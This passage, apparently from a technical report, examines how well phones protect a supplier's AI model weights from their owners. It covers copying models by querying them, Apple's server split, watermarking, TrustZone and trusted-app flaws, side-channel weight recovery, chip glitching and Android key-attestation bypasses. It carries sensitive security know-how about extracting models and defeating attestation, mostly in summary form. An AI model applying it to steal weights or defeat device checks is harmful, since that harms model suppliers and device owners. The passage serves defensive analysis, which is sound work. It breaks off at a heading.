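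In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues measured the baseline for attackers whose queries number less than 1% of the training examples. They assumed that the model returns only a label, such as "dog", and not its confidence in each possible label, as was true of all 24 popular Android apps they checked. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the surrogates were 11% to 49% accurate, compared with 57% to 96% for the originals.

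In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) attacked small models designed for microcontrollers, the simple chips in devices such as smart doorbells. Their attacker had 50,000 queries and also used labels alone.

| Test | Queries | Original's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten types of image, CIFAR-10 (Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-18) | Fewer than 500 | 95.91% | 19.88% |
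| Ten types of image, CIFAR-10 (Huckelberry and colleagues) | 50,000 | 84.30% | 83.00–84.40% |
| Is there a person in the photo? (Huckelberry and colleagues) | 50,000 | 85.60% | 69.60–72.00% |

The tests used different models, but the gap between the two CIFAR-10 results is so large that the number of queries probably explains most of it. The level of safety at the black-box baseline therefore depends on how many queries an attacker can make. A design that limits an attacker to the baseline at 500 queries may offer little protection against one who can make 50,000.

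An owner can make that many queries on their own phone in about an hour, judging by the speed of the models in the DynaMO tests. On the microcontrollers, the queries took 0.5 to 3.4 hours. No server counts the queries, and an owner who is copying the model won't report the unusual battery use.

The person detector was harder to copy. Huckelberry and colleagues point out that its yes-or-no answers reveal less. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, compared with up to 3.3 bits for one of ten labels. They also used half as many queries as the model had training images.

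Their attacker had a big advantage on both tasks because the queries were the original training images without their labels. A thief copying a specialist medical model may have no similar images. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), an attacker copied a tissue-image classifier by sending it mostly unsuitable pictures, including everyday objects. The surrogates were only 37% to 40% accurate.

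The results for language models are harder to interpret. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of training an eight-billion-weight surrogate on 1,000 text answers from a 70-billion-weight model. The surrogates averaged between 55.8% and 61.1% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Simply training on the answers did as well as the best of the more elaborate methods. But the surrogates started from a capable public model, and the main comparison omits both that model's score before training and the larger model's score. The study is therefore better evidence of which method works best than of how much ability the surrogates gained.

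More queries did not reliably help. When the number of queries rose from 100 to 10,000, the simple method's test scores stayed about the same, and its answers became much less like the original model's. Of the three other methods tested with different numbers of queries, two became less accurate as the number rose.

A protected model can also mislead people who try to copy it. One defence, adaptive misinformation, gives wrong answers to inputs unlike those the model was built for. Nayan and colleagues cite a result where it cut a surrogate model's accuracy to 14.3%, but they note that it fails if the attacker sends the kind of inputs the model was built for. When they tried two such defences on models from real apps, they couldn't get the models to load.

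### Using a model that stays hidden

An attacker who controls a phone may not need a copy of the model, because they can feed their own inputs to the hidden model, as the Core ML study and DeMistify showed. Isolated hardware doesn't prevent this, because an attacker who controls the kernel can send requests under a legitimate app's name, and the protected program can't reliably distinguish them from the app's own.

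At the average speed in the DynaMO tests, one phone could process more than a million images a day, enough to run a small business on someone else's model. A copy would still be more useful to the attacker, who otherwise needs another phone for every additional dozen or so images a second.

Keeping the model on a server doesn't fully prevent unauthorized use either. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, turned off two of macOS's security features and sent their own requests to Apple's server model. Apple offers only set tasks such as summarizing text, but the researchers built a working chatbot and ran thousands of test questions through the model. Unlike with a copied model, Apple could limit how much they used it.

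### Keeping the valuable part on a server

A supplier that assumes its shipped models will be copied can ship a small model and keep the better one on its servers. Apple divides its AI features this way. When Dittmar and colleagues tested them on macOS 15.4, proofreading, rewriting and image generation ran on the computer. Summarizing selected text, making lists and tables, and suggesting email replies ran on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system.

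Apple designed the system to protect users' data, but it also keeps the server model's weights away from anyone with a rooted device. A request works roughly as follows:

1. Apple checks that the device may use the service and gives it a long-lived token. A technique called a blind signature prevents Apple from linking that token to the user later.
2. The device exchanges the long-lived token for a batch of one-time tokens. It does this through a relay run by another company, which hides its internet address from Apple.
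3. The device checks the server's attestation, encrypts the request and sends it through the relay with a one-time token.
4. The server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer. Apple says that it doesn't store the request.

The user still loses some privacy, because text that could have stayed on the device now goes to a server. Encryption can't ensure that the server deletes a request after processing it, so the user depends on the server's software to do so. Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect, but they can't rebuild it from source code to check that the two match. Dittmar and colleagues also found that each one-time token comes with an extra number that can link it to the device's long-lived token, and so link requests from the same device. Only the server processing the request receives everything needed to make that link. Apple's software switches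 to the server automatically, without telling the user, and has no setting for using only local models.

The server also adds a delay and needs a connection. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) points out that speech and image recognition may have to send a lot of data, and that the user gets no answer without a connection. An app that reads road signs for a driver can't rely on a server the way an email summarizer can.

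In return, the supplier can count queries. Dittmar and colleagues could make about 1,000 requests a day with one long-lived token. A second check sometimes disabled a token for one or two months, in one case after 400 requests in a day. At 1,000 a day, the 50,000 queries in the microcontroller tests would take 50 days instead of about an hour on a phone. However, the limits could be exceeded, because one device could obtain six long-lived tokens in a row and some one-time tokens worked up to five times. A daily limit of 1,000 also wouldn't stop someone from collecting the 1,000 answers that Liu, Zhao and colleagues used for each language-model surrogate.

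### Publishing the weights or marking them

A supplier that expects its weights to be copied anyway can publish them, which saves the cost of protecting them and lets the model run on any phone at full speed. But publishing gives the model to everyone at once, including companies that encryption would have deterred. It can also make the supplier's private, fine-tuned versions easier to steal, because the attacks on ArrowCloak and similar disguises relied on having the public base model.

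Suppliers can also mark a model so that they can identify a stolen copy. Huang and colleagues' survey lists this kind of accountability as a separate goal from secrecy, because an owner may still need to prove ownership after the other protections fail. The usual mark, called a watermark, is a secret behavior. For example, a road-sign model might recognize stop signs correctly unless the photo has a small square in one corner, in which case it answers "keep left". A supplier who suspects theft can send such photos to another company's app and check whether it gives the same wrong answer.

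Developers normally add a watermark during training, but many don't know how, and finished models on phones are read-only. THEMIS would let an app store add one afterwards. It extracts the model from the app and uses the published description of the file format to rebuild the model in an editable form. It then adds the watermark by changing the weights of a layer near the output, and puts the model back into the app.

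The tool calculates the new weights without any training. Let *T* be the inputs that reach this layer when the model sees marked photos. The layer's scores for the possible labels are

*Y* = *TW* + *b*

For each photo, the tool swaps the score for the true label with the score for the secret one. If "stop" scored 9 and "keep left" scored 2, they become 2 and 9. It then solves for weights that would produce the swapped scores, *Y*′:

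*W*′ = *T*⁺(*Y*′ − *b*)

Here *T*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *T*, which gives the closest fit when no exact solution exists.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on three types of image model and four datasets. When the tool had plenty of suitable images, the marked models gave the secret answer for 93% to 99% of marked photos and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. An app store often wouldn't have such images. When the tool had to make its own, the models gave the secret answer for 80% to 90% of marked photos, and accuracy fell by between 3.5 and 12.8 points. Few developers would accept the larger losses. The researchers proposed treating a model as stolen if it gives the secret answer at least 40% of the time, a threshold that separated 100 marked models from 100 unmarked ones.

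The tool successfully marked the models in 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81.14%), meaning that the apps still worked and responded to the mark. This figure doesn't measure whether the team caught any thieves. The tool failed on some of the other apps because they had protection against repackaging or used unfamiliar decryption methods, so it can fail on the apps whose developers have done most to protect them.

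It is also unclear how well the watermark would survive a thief's attempts to remove it. It survived when the team trained surrogates from marked models, but they didn't test fine-tuning or pruning (deleting less important weights), reasoning that phone models are read-only. However, a thief could use the same methods as the team's own tool, which makes such models editable, or as REOM, a tool described in Huang and colleagues' survey that makes them trainable again.

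The evidence is worse for language models. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three ways of hiding a signal in a model's answers so that surrogates trained on them would inherit it. None worked consistently across different copying methods. Translating the answers into French and back before training weakened the signal from one method, but also lowered the surrogate's average test score from 58.1% to 48.6%.

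A THEMIS-style watermark also makes the model deliberately give a wrong answer when a secret pattern is present. One of the apps in the study identifies skin cancers, and its watermarked model mislabels a melanoma when it detects the pattern. Anyone who learned the pattern could cause that mistake. A supplier can check for the watermark only in apps it can test, so it won't detect a thief who uses the model privately.

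### What protection still achieves

Supporters of protection can accept that any model might leak and still think it worth defending. Protection can delay the first theft, and encryption deters casual copiers.

Training a surrogate on a model's answers often produces a less accurate copy. The person detector's surrogates were about 14 to 16 points less accurate than the original, even with the original training images. Hiding the weights therefore protects something valuable when a product needs that extra accuracy. It does much less for the CIFAR-10 model, whose surrogates were about as accurate as the original.

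Hardware isolation offers most to a specialist model that gives short answers and whose inputs are hard to collect, such as one that reads unusual medical scans. A thief who can't reach the weights would have to gather thousands of suitable scans to copy the model. Isolation offers little to a model that sorts everyday photos, because a thief can download photos and query the model with them on their own phone.

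## Does secure hardware hold against the person who owns the device?

Isolation can protect that medical model only if the chip, and the small amount of trusted code on it, can withstand the phone's owner.

The public record is mixed. Researchers have repeatedly broken into the secure world of retail phones through software flaws, often with methods that work on every phone of the same model. They have also taken over some phone chips by physical means. Attempts to copy a complete AI model by measuring a chip's power use or radio emissions have been much less successful. The phone attacks targeted keys, PINs and protected films, so they are only indirect evidence of how well secure hardware protects AI models.

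### Flaws in the secure world's software

The secure world runs trusted apps, small programs that do jobs such as checking fingerprints. An attacker who controls the kernel can send these apps any request, and a flaw in one app can give the attacker a foothold. A flaw in the secure world's operating system is worse, because that system can access all memory in both worlds, as *ReZone* (2022) explains. An attacker who takes over that system can read a model running in TrustZone or in a pKVM virtual machine.

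These problems date back to at least 2017, when Beniamini, of Google's Project Zero security team, found that the two main TEEs on Android phones had weaker defences than ordinary operating systems.

In *Trust Dies in Darkness*, Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool (2022) used a cryptographic flaw to extract hardware-protected keys from Samsung Galaxy phones. The secure world encrypts these keys before Android stores them, but an attacker could make it reuse a number that should be different for each encryption. The cipher then combines two messages (here, keys) with the same hidden string of bits, flipping each message bit where the string has a 1. Suppose the hidden string is 0110. A message the attacker knows, 1010, becomes 1100, and a secret one, 0011, becomes 0101. The attacker combines the two encrypted messages in the same way to get 1001, then combines that with the known message to get the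 secret, 0011.

Even the latest phones were vulnerable, because an attacker could switch them back to the flawed method. The attacks applied to about 100 million phones. If a supplier had kept a model's decryption key in that store, an attacker could have extracted the key and decrypted the model.

Other flaws came from a standard that many manufacturers share. A request to a trusted app can contain plain numbers or references to blocks of memory, and the standard left each app's developer to check which the app had received. An app without that check may treat a number from the attacker as a memory address, which usually lets the attacker read and write any of the app's memory. In *GlobalConfusion* (2024), Busch, Mao and Payer searched 14,777 trusted apps for this mistake. They confirmed 9 known cases and 10 that developers had silently fixed, and found 14 new critical ones. These flaws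 affected phones with billions of users.

Fixing a flaw in a trusted app does not always protect the phone. Phones load these apps from ordinary storage, which the kernel controls, and accept any version with a valid signature. An owner who controls the kernel can therefore put back the flawed version, because its signature is still valid. To reject it, the phone must keep a protected record of the oldest version it may load, and the manufacturer must update that record after each fix.

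Manufacturers often fail to prevent phones from loading old, flawed versions of trusted apps. In *Spill the TeA*, Busch, Mao and Payer (2024) collected 35,541 trusted apps from 1,330 firmware images, covering the five most common phone brands. Starting from 37 known flaws, they found 2,582 cases in which phones could load a flawed version after a fix existed, and 265 of these remained in the latest firmware. Samsung told them that models released after the Galaxy S22 have this protection, but that the company could not add it to the older phones they had reported.

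One attack combined the missing check with the missing version record. CCC's *Not To Be Trusted* (2025), a talk at a German hacker conference, describes how researchers unlocked a fully updated Xiaomi phone through Xiaomi's official process, then went from root access to the highest privilege level. They could then read and write all memory, including that of other trusted apps. They made the phone accept any PIN and extracted a key that protects films from copying. That key is closely comparable to a model's weights, because a supplier is trying to keep both secret from the phone's owner.

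TZ-LLM would probably have failed to protect the model's weights on the Xiaomi phone. Wang and colleagues assume that trusted apps may be hostile, but they rely on the secure world's operating system to keep those apps away from the model. On that phone, the compromised app could get access to any physical memory through another secure-world program.

According to the CCC talk, the TEE accepts only the vendor's signed code even after the owner unlocks and roots the phone. Unlocking therefore gives the owner a kernel from which to attack the secure world, but not direct access to it. On most devices, also according to the talk, an attacker with control of the kernel can use any of several known flaws to take over a trusted app. Getting from there to full control takes at least one more flaw, and how easy that is depends on the phone.

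### Who benefits from better bug finding

Outsiders have had difficulty testing secure-world software because it is closed and they cannot watch it run on the phone. In *TÄMU*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a tool that runs trusted apps on an ordinary computer instead. They ran 67 apps from four TEEs and fuzzed 30 of them, feeding each one large numbers of varied inputs to make it fail. They found 17 new flaws in 11 apps. They took this as a sign that even manufacturers, who have the source code, had not fuzzed their apps.

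TÄMU uses ordinary automation, but its slowest step is manual. 94% of the apps studied call functions private to one TEE, and somebody has to reverse engineer those functions. In Doria and colleagues' tests, the best AI systems matched expert humans at reverse engineering and worked several times as fast. AI could therefore greatly reduce the human work in this kind of testing, although Doria and colleagues did not test the systems on trusted apps.

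Manufacturers can use the same bug-finding tools, and they have the advantage of the source code. But a manufacturer has to find the flaw, fix it, deliver the update and block the old version. An owner who wants the model's weights can refuse the update or buy an older phone. On phones that still load old versions, attackers can also use each published fix to find the flaw. Better bug finding will therefore help owners more than suppliers until manufacturers reliably block old versions.

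### What pKVM's certificate covers

The best evidence for isolation on phones concerns pKVM, Android's hypervisor. Google's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* reports that pKVM reached Level 5 of SESIP, a security standard for connected devices, in August 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Android pKVM Earns Highest Level of Security Assurance* explains that Level 1 is the developer's own assessment, while Levels 4 and 5 require a rigorous evaluation.

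Dekra, a certification laboratory, evaluated pKVM. The evaluation included AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability analysis and penetration testing in the Common Criteria, an international standard for security products. A system that passes should resist skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. Google says pKVM is the first software security system for mass-market consumer electronics to reach this level.

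The certificate is much stronger evidence than a manufacturer's own assurance, and pKVM is small enough for evaluators to examine closely. But the certificate covers only the hypervisor, not the phones that use it. Protecting a model also requires secure start-up code, a sound secure world and an accelerator that cannot leak the weights. Google acknowledges that many TEEs have no formal certification or are certified only at lower levels. On a phone with pKVM, a secure-world flaw like Xiaomi's could expose the memory that pKVM hides from the kernel, even if pKVM had no flaws.

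A certificate also covers only the version the laboratory evaluated, and later changes can introduce new flaws. Google's announcement does not list the attacks Dekra tried or the phones it used. Google plans to require manufacturers to use isolation technology of the same standard for various security operations, but the announcement gives no date.

### Measuring the chip while it runs the model

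An attacker can also learn secrets without finding a software flaw by using a side channel, which leaks information through something other than a program's output, such as its power use, radio emissions or pattern of memory accesses. TZ-LLM, FlexServe and ASGARD all exclude side-channel and physical attacks, so their results don't show whether they would protect a model from an owner who puts a probe on the chip.

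The most direct attacks use the fact that a chip's power use and emissions depend on the bits it is processing. A layer adds up its products one at a time:

*z*ᵢ₊₁ = *z*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

The attacker knows the input *x*ᵢ and the running total *z*ᵢ, guesses the weight *w*ᵢ, and predicts how many 1s the result will contain in binary. Suppose the total starts at zero and the attacker tries inputs of 3 and 5. If the weight is 3, the results are 9 (1001) and 15 (1111), so the number of 1s rises from two to four. If the weight is 5, the results are 15 (1111) and 25 (11001), so the number falls from four to three. A stronger signal for the second input therefore suggests a weight of 3. Real measurements are very noisy, so the attacker needs a huge number of them.

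In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights this way from two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. They assumed the attacker could open the device, knew the model's architecture and had identical hardware to practise on. The attack on the Jetson Nano used about 15 million recordings over 10 days, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026). Collecting the recordings took one day on the Orin Nano.

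After that, Horvath and colleagues needed five or six minutes to calculate each weight. At five minutes each, a model with eight billion weights would take one machine about 76,000 years. Attackers could divide the work among many machines, but the attack would still be practical only for much smaller models.

A more basic obstacle is the number of recordings an attacker may need, even with noise-free measurements. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, know of no attack on such devices that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model. Three of them also worked on *BarraCUDA*, so they are familiar with what these attacks can do. To find out why full recovery is so hard, they simulated an attacker whose measurements had no noise. Recovering the exact weights of even simple networks could take more than 150,000 recordings, compared with fewer than ten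 for an AES key.

One reason is rounding. In the 16-bit format that many models use, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125. If the running total is 8, adding either 0.001 or 0.002 leaves it at 8, so the attacker can't tell which one the chip added by measuring the total. Another reason is that a network discards information as it works, because it has to give the same answer for many different photos of dogs. The numbers in deeper layers vary less, so the attacker has less to compare.

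An approximate copy of the weights is enough for a thief and is easier to get than an exact one. Even so, the number of recordings needed grew exponentially with the number of layers. In the noise-free simulation, an eight-layer network took 5,000 recordings and an 11-layer one took 20,000, while 200,000 were not enough for the 21-layer ResNet-18. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million.

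Copying a model by querying it may take fewer resources, as Huckelberry and colleagues' copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier suggest. Qaiss and colleagues simulated different models, but a thief would still have good reason to try queries first.

Other measurements reveal a model's architecture or its user's data instead of its weights. TPUXtract, an attack by researchers at NC State, recovers the type and size of every layer in a model running on Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial AI accelerator. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes measurements of a one-billion-weight language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer. The attack targets the user's prompts and the model's answers, so it threatens the user more than the supplier. *Kraken* (2026), by contrast, extends weight extraction to Tensor Cores, the parts of Nvidia's GPUs that do most of the computation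 in language models, and includes a first look at what language models leak at a distance.

Some side-channel attacks need no equipment. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) shows how to recover weights from a model inside SGX, Intel's TEE, by watching which parts of memory the program uses. SGX leaves the operating system in control of the tables that map the protected program's memory, so a hostile kernel can track its accesses. On phones, the secure world and pKVM manage their own tables, which blocks this method, but the kernel may still get some information from caches it shares with them.

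Developers can reduce such leaks by writing programs whose memory accesses do not depend on secret values. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) does this for training on servers but excludes attacks that measure power consumption.

### Opening the phone

An owner can also try to read the memory chip, whose contents TrustZone leaves unencrypted. Server TEEs usually encrypt memory to protect against people who tap its connections, but *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, by Peng, Li and Zhang, points to serious design flaws in that encryption. Many of these TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address the same way, so somebody who watches for long enough sees patterns.

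The TEE.fail attack of 2025 exploited patterns in encrypted memory. Researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, recorded the encrypted traffic and recovered secrets, including attestation keys. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used such patterns to steal models from server TEEs. Its method generates new weights that do the same job as the original ones, without valid inputs or knowledge of the model's structure. The more than 8,000 sets of weights it generated were 77% to 97% accurate.

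These attacks do not carry over directly to phones. Server memory plugs into sockets, so an attacker can insert a device between the memory and the processor. Phone makers usually solder the memory in place, often on top of the processor, which makes the connections much harder to reach. But an attacker who did reach them on a TrustZone phone could read the data without analysing patterns, because it is not encrypted. Future phones that encrypt memory will be safer only if their encryption avoids the repetition these attacks exploit.

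Attacking the phone's start-up code may be easier than reading its memory chip. In Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025), two engineers describe using electromagnetic pulses to disrupt a MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a recent chip found in many Android phones. They gained control at the highest privilege level before Android started. Each attempt took about a second and succeeded between 0.1% and 1% of the time, so a successful attack would take two to 17 minutes on average.

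Ledger's researchers took about three months to develop the attack on MediaTek's chip. MediaTek cannot fix the weakness with an update because the affected code is built into the chip. The company replied that it designs the chip for consumer products and does not harden it against such attacks. Ledger sells cryptocurrency hardware wallets, so it benefits when phones look unsafe, but MediaTek did not dispute the result.

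In March 2026 the same laboratory revealed an attack that needed only a laptop and a USB cable. It recovered the PIN of a CMF Phone 1 and decrypted the phone's storage in 45 seconds, according to Android Authority's *Security researchers broke into a MediaTek-powered Nothing phone in just 45 seconds*. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026) attributes the flaw to a logic error in the software that starts the phone. The Defiant's *Ledger Uncovers Security Vulnerability That Could Affect 25% of Android Phones* reports that the error exposed the root keys for the phone's storage encryption, so an attacker could decrypt the data on another computer.

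MediaTek sent phone makers a fix in January 2026 and wrote in its *March 2026 Product Security Bulletin* (2026) that it knew of no attacks using the flaw. The fix protects a phone's owner from a thief, but an owner who wants to extract a supplier's model can choose not to install the fix.

Android Authority points out that Pixels, iPhones and many Snapdragon phones keep their most sensitive keys in a separate security processor. But the model still runs on the main processor.

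### How much work each attack takes

On a rooted phone, a simple tool that searches memory can be enough to defeat software-only protection. Breaking hardware isolation takes more skill, but the effort needed to repeat an attack matters as much as the effort needed to carry it out the first time.

| Attack | Skill and equipment | Does it work on other phones? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search an app's memory on a rooted phone | Moderate skill, no special equipment | Yes, and often on other apps | Complete models, often |
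| Use a known flaw in an old trusted app | Expert skill for the first attack, much less after publication; no special equipment | Yes, wherever the phone accepts the old app | From one trusted app to all memory |
| Find a new secure-world flaw | Expert skill, no special equipment | Yes, until the manufacturer fixes it and blocks the old version | Depends on the flaw |
| Disrupt the chip with electromagnetic pulses | Hardware experts, about three months for Ledger; pulse generator and opened phone | Yes, on the same chip, but each phone needs opening | Full control of the phone |
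| Measure emissions to recover weights | Specialists; probe and identical practice device | The method does, but each model needs new measurements | Some weights, no complete realistic model so far |

Hardware isolation therefore makes the first theft much harder if the phone has no known, usable flaw. On a phone that accepts old trusted apps, much of that advantage disappears once somebody publishes a working attack. A model thief has to break into only one phone, although having to break into each one would discourage somebody who wants to unlock many devices.

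Restricting the model to recent phones with certified isolation, reliable rollback protection and current updates would rule out many of the known attacks. But the supplier would lose some customers and would need a way to tell which phones qualify.

### A test that would settle the matter

None of the phone attacks targeted a language model in isolated hardware, and the isolation prototypes ran on development boards. A public contest could supply the missing evidence. The organizers would train a new model privately and put it on current retail phones from several manufacturers, once with software-only protection and once in isolated hardware. Independent teams would get the phones, root access where they could obtain it, current AI tools, and a fixed amount of time and equipment.

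A team would succeed if it produced a copy clearly more accurate than the black-box baseline. It would then have to repeat the attack on another phone of the same type. The organizers would record how long each successful attack took, how much it cost and whether the team had to open the phone.

If the teams copied the isolated model almost as quickly as the other one, isolation would not be worth using on those phones. If they failed, or succeeded only after months of specialist work, the case for isolation would be much stronger. The organizers should repeat the contest on the same phones a year or two later, using every flaw published in the meantime, because an expensive model may have to stay secret that long and a phone that resists attack when new may become vulnerable after its updates stop.

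## Can a model's supplier tell a rooted device from an intact one?

A supplier that wants to send its model only to phones with sound isolation has to check each phone over the internet. The evidence has to come from the phone's secure hardware, with a signature that the kernel can't forge, because a hostile kernel can change what the app sees and sends.

Android's key attestation lets a supplier check whether a phone booted intact software, but it can't detect an owner who took over the kernel after a clean start. If the supplier's server sends the model to an ordinary app once the phone passes this check, a later exploit can expose the weights. The weights can stay secret even after the kernel is compromised if the server instead sends a key that only an isolated environment can use.

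### How key attestation works

Suppose an app wants to download a protected model. Attestation takes six steps:

1. The supplier's server creates a random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the app.
2. The app passes the challenge to the phone's key store, which creates a new pair of keys in secure hardware. The private key never leaves that hardware, but the public key can go anywhere.
3. The secure hardware produces a certificate containing the public key, the challenge and a description of the phone. It signs the certificate with a separate attestation key.
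4. The app sends the server this certificate and the chain of certificates behind it. Each one carries a signature from the next, up to a root certificate that belongs to Google.
5. The server checks every signature, confirms that the root is Google's and looks for the challenge it sent. It also checks Google's published list of revoked certificates.
6. The server reads the description of the phone and decides whether to trust it.

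Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers to check a phone's attestation certificates on a server, because a compromised phone could fake the result. The server also has to confirm that the key is in secure hardware. Some old phones produce similar certificates in software, using a signing key that anyone can find in Android's public source code.

The challenge prevents somebody from reusing an old certificate. Using a program that searches for flaws in security protocols, Aldoseri, Chothia and colleagues (2023) found in *Symbolic Modelling of Remote Attestation Protocols for Device and App Integrity* that Google's recommended procedure left the challenge out. An owner could have collected a certificate while the phone was intact, rooted the phone and then presented the certificate. Google accepted the finding and said it would correct its instructions.

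According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, the certificate contains the bootloader's state, the boot result, the patch dates and a fingerprint of the key that verified the system. The phone records the boot result before Android runs, so a later kernel exploit doesn't change it.

| Phone | Bootloader | Boot state in the certificate | Is the kernel sound now? |
|---|---|---|---|
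| Intact, with the manufacturer's system | Locked | Verified | Yes |
| Owner unlocked it and changed the system | Unlocked | Unverified | No |
| Owner installed another system and locked it again | Locked | Self-signed | Depends on that system |
| Owner exploited the kernel after a clean start | Locked | Verified | No |

The server can't distinguish the exploited phone from the intact one. Aldoseri and colleagues note that all the attestation systems they studied rely on the assumption that nobody can root a running phone. A server can reduce the risk by refusing phones that lack recent patches, since those phones are more likely to have known kernel flaws. That doesn't help against a flaw the manufacturer hasn't fixed yet.

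### Play Integrity

Developers who don't want to check certificates themselves can use Play Integrity, a Google service that assesses the phone and gives the developer's server a verdict. It also identifies the app and reports whether Google Play installed it. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains that all three device verdicts have required key attestation on those versions since May 2025.

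| Verdict | What the phone needs |
|---|---|
| Basic | Key attestation; the bootloader can be locked or unlocked |
| Device | A locked bootloader and a certified system from the manufacturer |
| Strong | Everything in the device verdict, plus security updates from the last year |

A supplier that accepts the basic verdict therefore doesn't exclude rooted phones. Requiring the strong verdict excludes many intact phones, since Google estimated that the rule about updates would cut strong verdicts by about 14.5%. None of the three verdicts requires evidence that the kernel is still sound.

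When Google (2024) announced the change, it expected bypasses to become much harder and more expensive. It also planned to adjust Play Integrity verdicts when it saw signs of a stolen key or an unusual number of requests. A supplier that checks certificates directly would have to build that monitoring itself. However, Play Integrity can temporarily use other evidence when hardware attestation is unavailable, which makes its verdicts harder to interpret than the underlying certificates.

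### The same phone under two protocols

Suppose a locked phone starts at nine o'clock with the manufacturer's system, and its app requests an 8 GB model at ten. At noon, the owner roots the phone with a kernel exploit, without restarting it.

In a gated download, the server uses attestation only to decide whether to send the model:

1. At ten, the phone presents a valid certificate with a verified boot state. The server sends the model over an encrypted connection.
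2. The app saves the model in encrypted form, perhaps with a key from the hardware key store. To answer a question, it decrypts the weights into its own memory.
3. After noon, the owner waits for the app to load the model and copies the weights from memory.

Asking the phone for a new certificate every hour wouldn't help, because the boot state would still be "verified". The owner could also root the phone before the model arrived and still receive it, because the certificate accurately describes the boot state but doesn't cover the memory where the weights would be stored.

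The alternative is an isolated key, which a TEE or protected virtual machine creates and never releases:

1. At ten, the isolated environment creates a pair of keys. The attestation covers the public key and identifies the program running in the environment.
2. The server encrypts the weights, *W*, with a model key, *K*. It then encrypts *K* with the environment's public key, *P*, and sends both results, Enc*ₖ*(*W*) and Enc*ₚ*(*K*).
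3. The environment uses its private key to recover *K*, then decrypts and runs the model in memory that the kernel can't read.
4. After noon, the owner can copy both encrypted messages from storage. Recovering *W* requires *K*, and recovering *K* requires the private key, which is still in the isolated environment.

The owner can now send the model as many questions as they like, but can't read its weights without exploiting a flaw in the hardware or its trusted software. If the owner had unlocked the bootloader instead, the server could have refused the phone under either protocol.

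Keeping only the key in secure hardware isn't enough to protect a model. Aldoseri and colleagues designed a protocol that encrypts secret program code with the public half of an attested key in Android's key store. They proved that the protocol kept the code secret under their assumptions, and it averaged 2.74 seconds over 100 runs on a Samsung A73. But the key store returns the decrypted code to the app, and they acknowledge that the protection fails if somebody compromises the phone while it is running. A model delivered this way would have the same weakness.

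The server must also verify which program will receive the key. Otherwise, an owner could use their own program in a genuine isolated environment to request the model and copy out the weights. ASGARD addresses this by starting its virtual machine only if the model's supplier has signed the software inside.

### Leaked keys and the move away from them

Attestation also depends on the key that signs the certificate. For years, manufacturers installed these keys at the factory, often giving one key to a whole batch of phones. According to Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026), keys commonly leak because some manufacturers expose them in their own software packages or because attackers extract them through flaws in TEEs. Guardsquare sells app protection, but Google also acknowledges the leaks and publishes a policy for revoking the keys.

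An attacker with a leaked key can sign a certificate for an intact phone that doesn't exist. This defeats a gated download. It can also defeat an isolated key, because the certificate can describe a key as isolated when the attacker holds it in ordinary memory. If the server accepts the leaked key's signature as proof of an isolated environment, it encrypts the model key in a form the attacker can decrypt.

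Google says it usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak, but sometimes takes longer, for example when revocation would affect many phones. A bank can respond to a revoked key by ending a session or blocking a payment, but a model supplier has no such remedy if the thief already has the weights.

Google's longer-term solution is remote key provisioning. The phone uses a secret it generated itself to prove its identity to a Google server, and receives short-lived certificates for its own attestation keys. Phones share no factory key that could leak, and Google can revoke one phone's key without affecting a whole batch. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method.

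Google also introduced a new root certificate in February 2026. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* confirms that phones with remotely provisioned keys switched to it entirely on April 10. Phones with factory keys will stay on the old root indefinitely, so a server must trust both roots to support them. A supplier of an expensive model could instead accept only the new root. This would shut out all leaked factory keys at once, but also every customer whose phone still uses a factory key.

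Remote provisioning doesn't help if the phone records its own state incorrectly. Guardsquare points out that flaws in the start-up software of some phones let an owner run a modified system while the secure hardware still receives a report that the bootloader is locked. Some of these phones have remotely provisioned keys. The resulting certificate is genuine but contains the wrong bootloader state, which is enough to pass the check that gates a download. An isolated key stays protected only if the same flaw doesn't let the owner change the hypervisor or secure world that protects it.

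### Mistakes on the server

A sound certificate does not help if the server reads it incorrectly. Black Hat's *Breaking Chains* (2025), the description of a conference talk, reports several flaws in a system that used key attestation to keep out bots. One was a systemic problem in Google's open-source library for reading the certificate chains. The speaker used the flaws to get past the bot protection.

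According to Conference Intel's *Breaking Chains*, a machine-written summary of the talk, the library's flaw let a key in ordinary memory pass as one in secure hardware. Google's guide warns about a similar mistake, which is to trust a false description in a certificate that an attacker has added to the end of a genuine chain. The server must use only the description nearest the root.

If a server accepts a software key as a hardware key, both protocols fail for the same reason they do when an attestation key leaks. In this case, though, the supplier can fix its own server without waiting for phone owners to install anything. Conference Intel reports that bots fell from 30% to 2% of traffic after the library was fixed. That is a large improvement for a service fighting bots, but a supplier whose weights reached 2% of the attackers would still have lost the model.

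### When one phone answers for another

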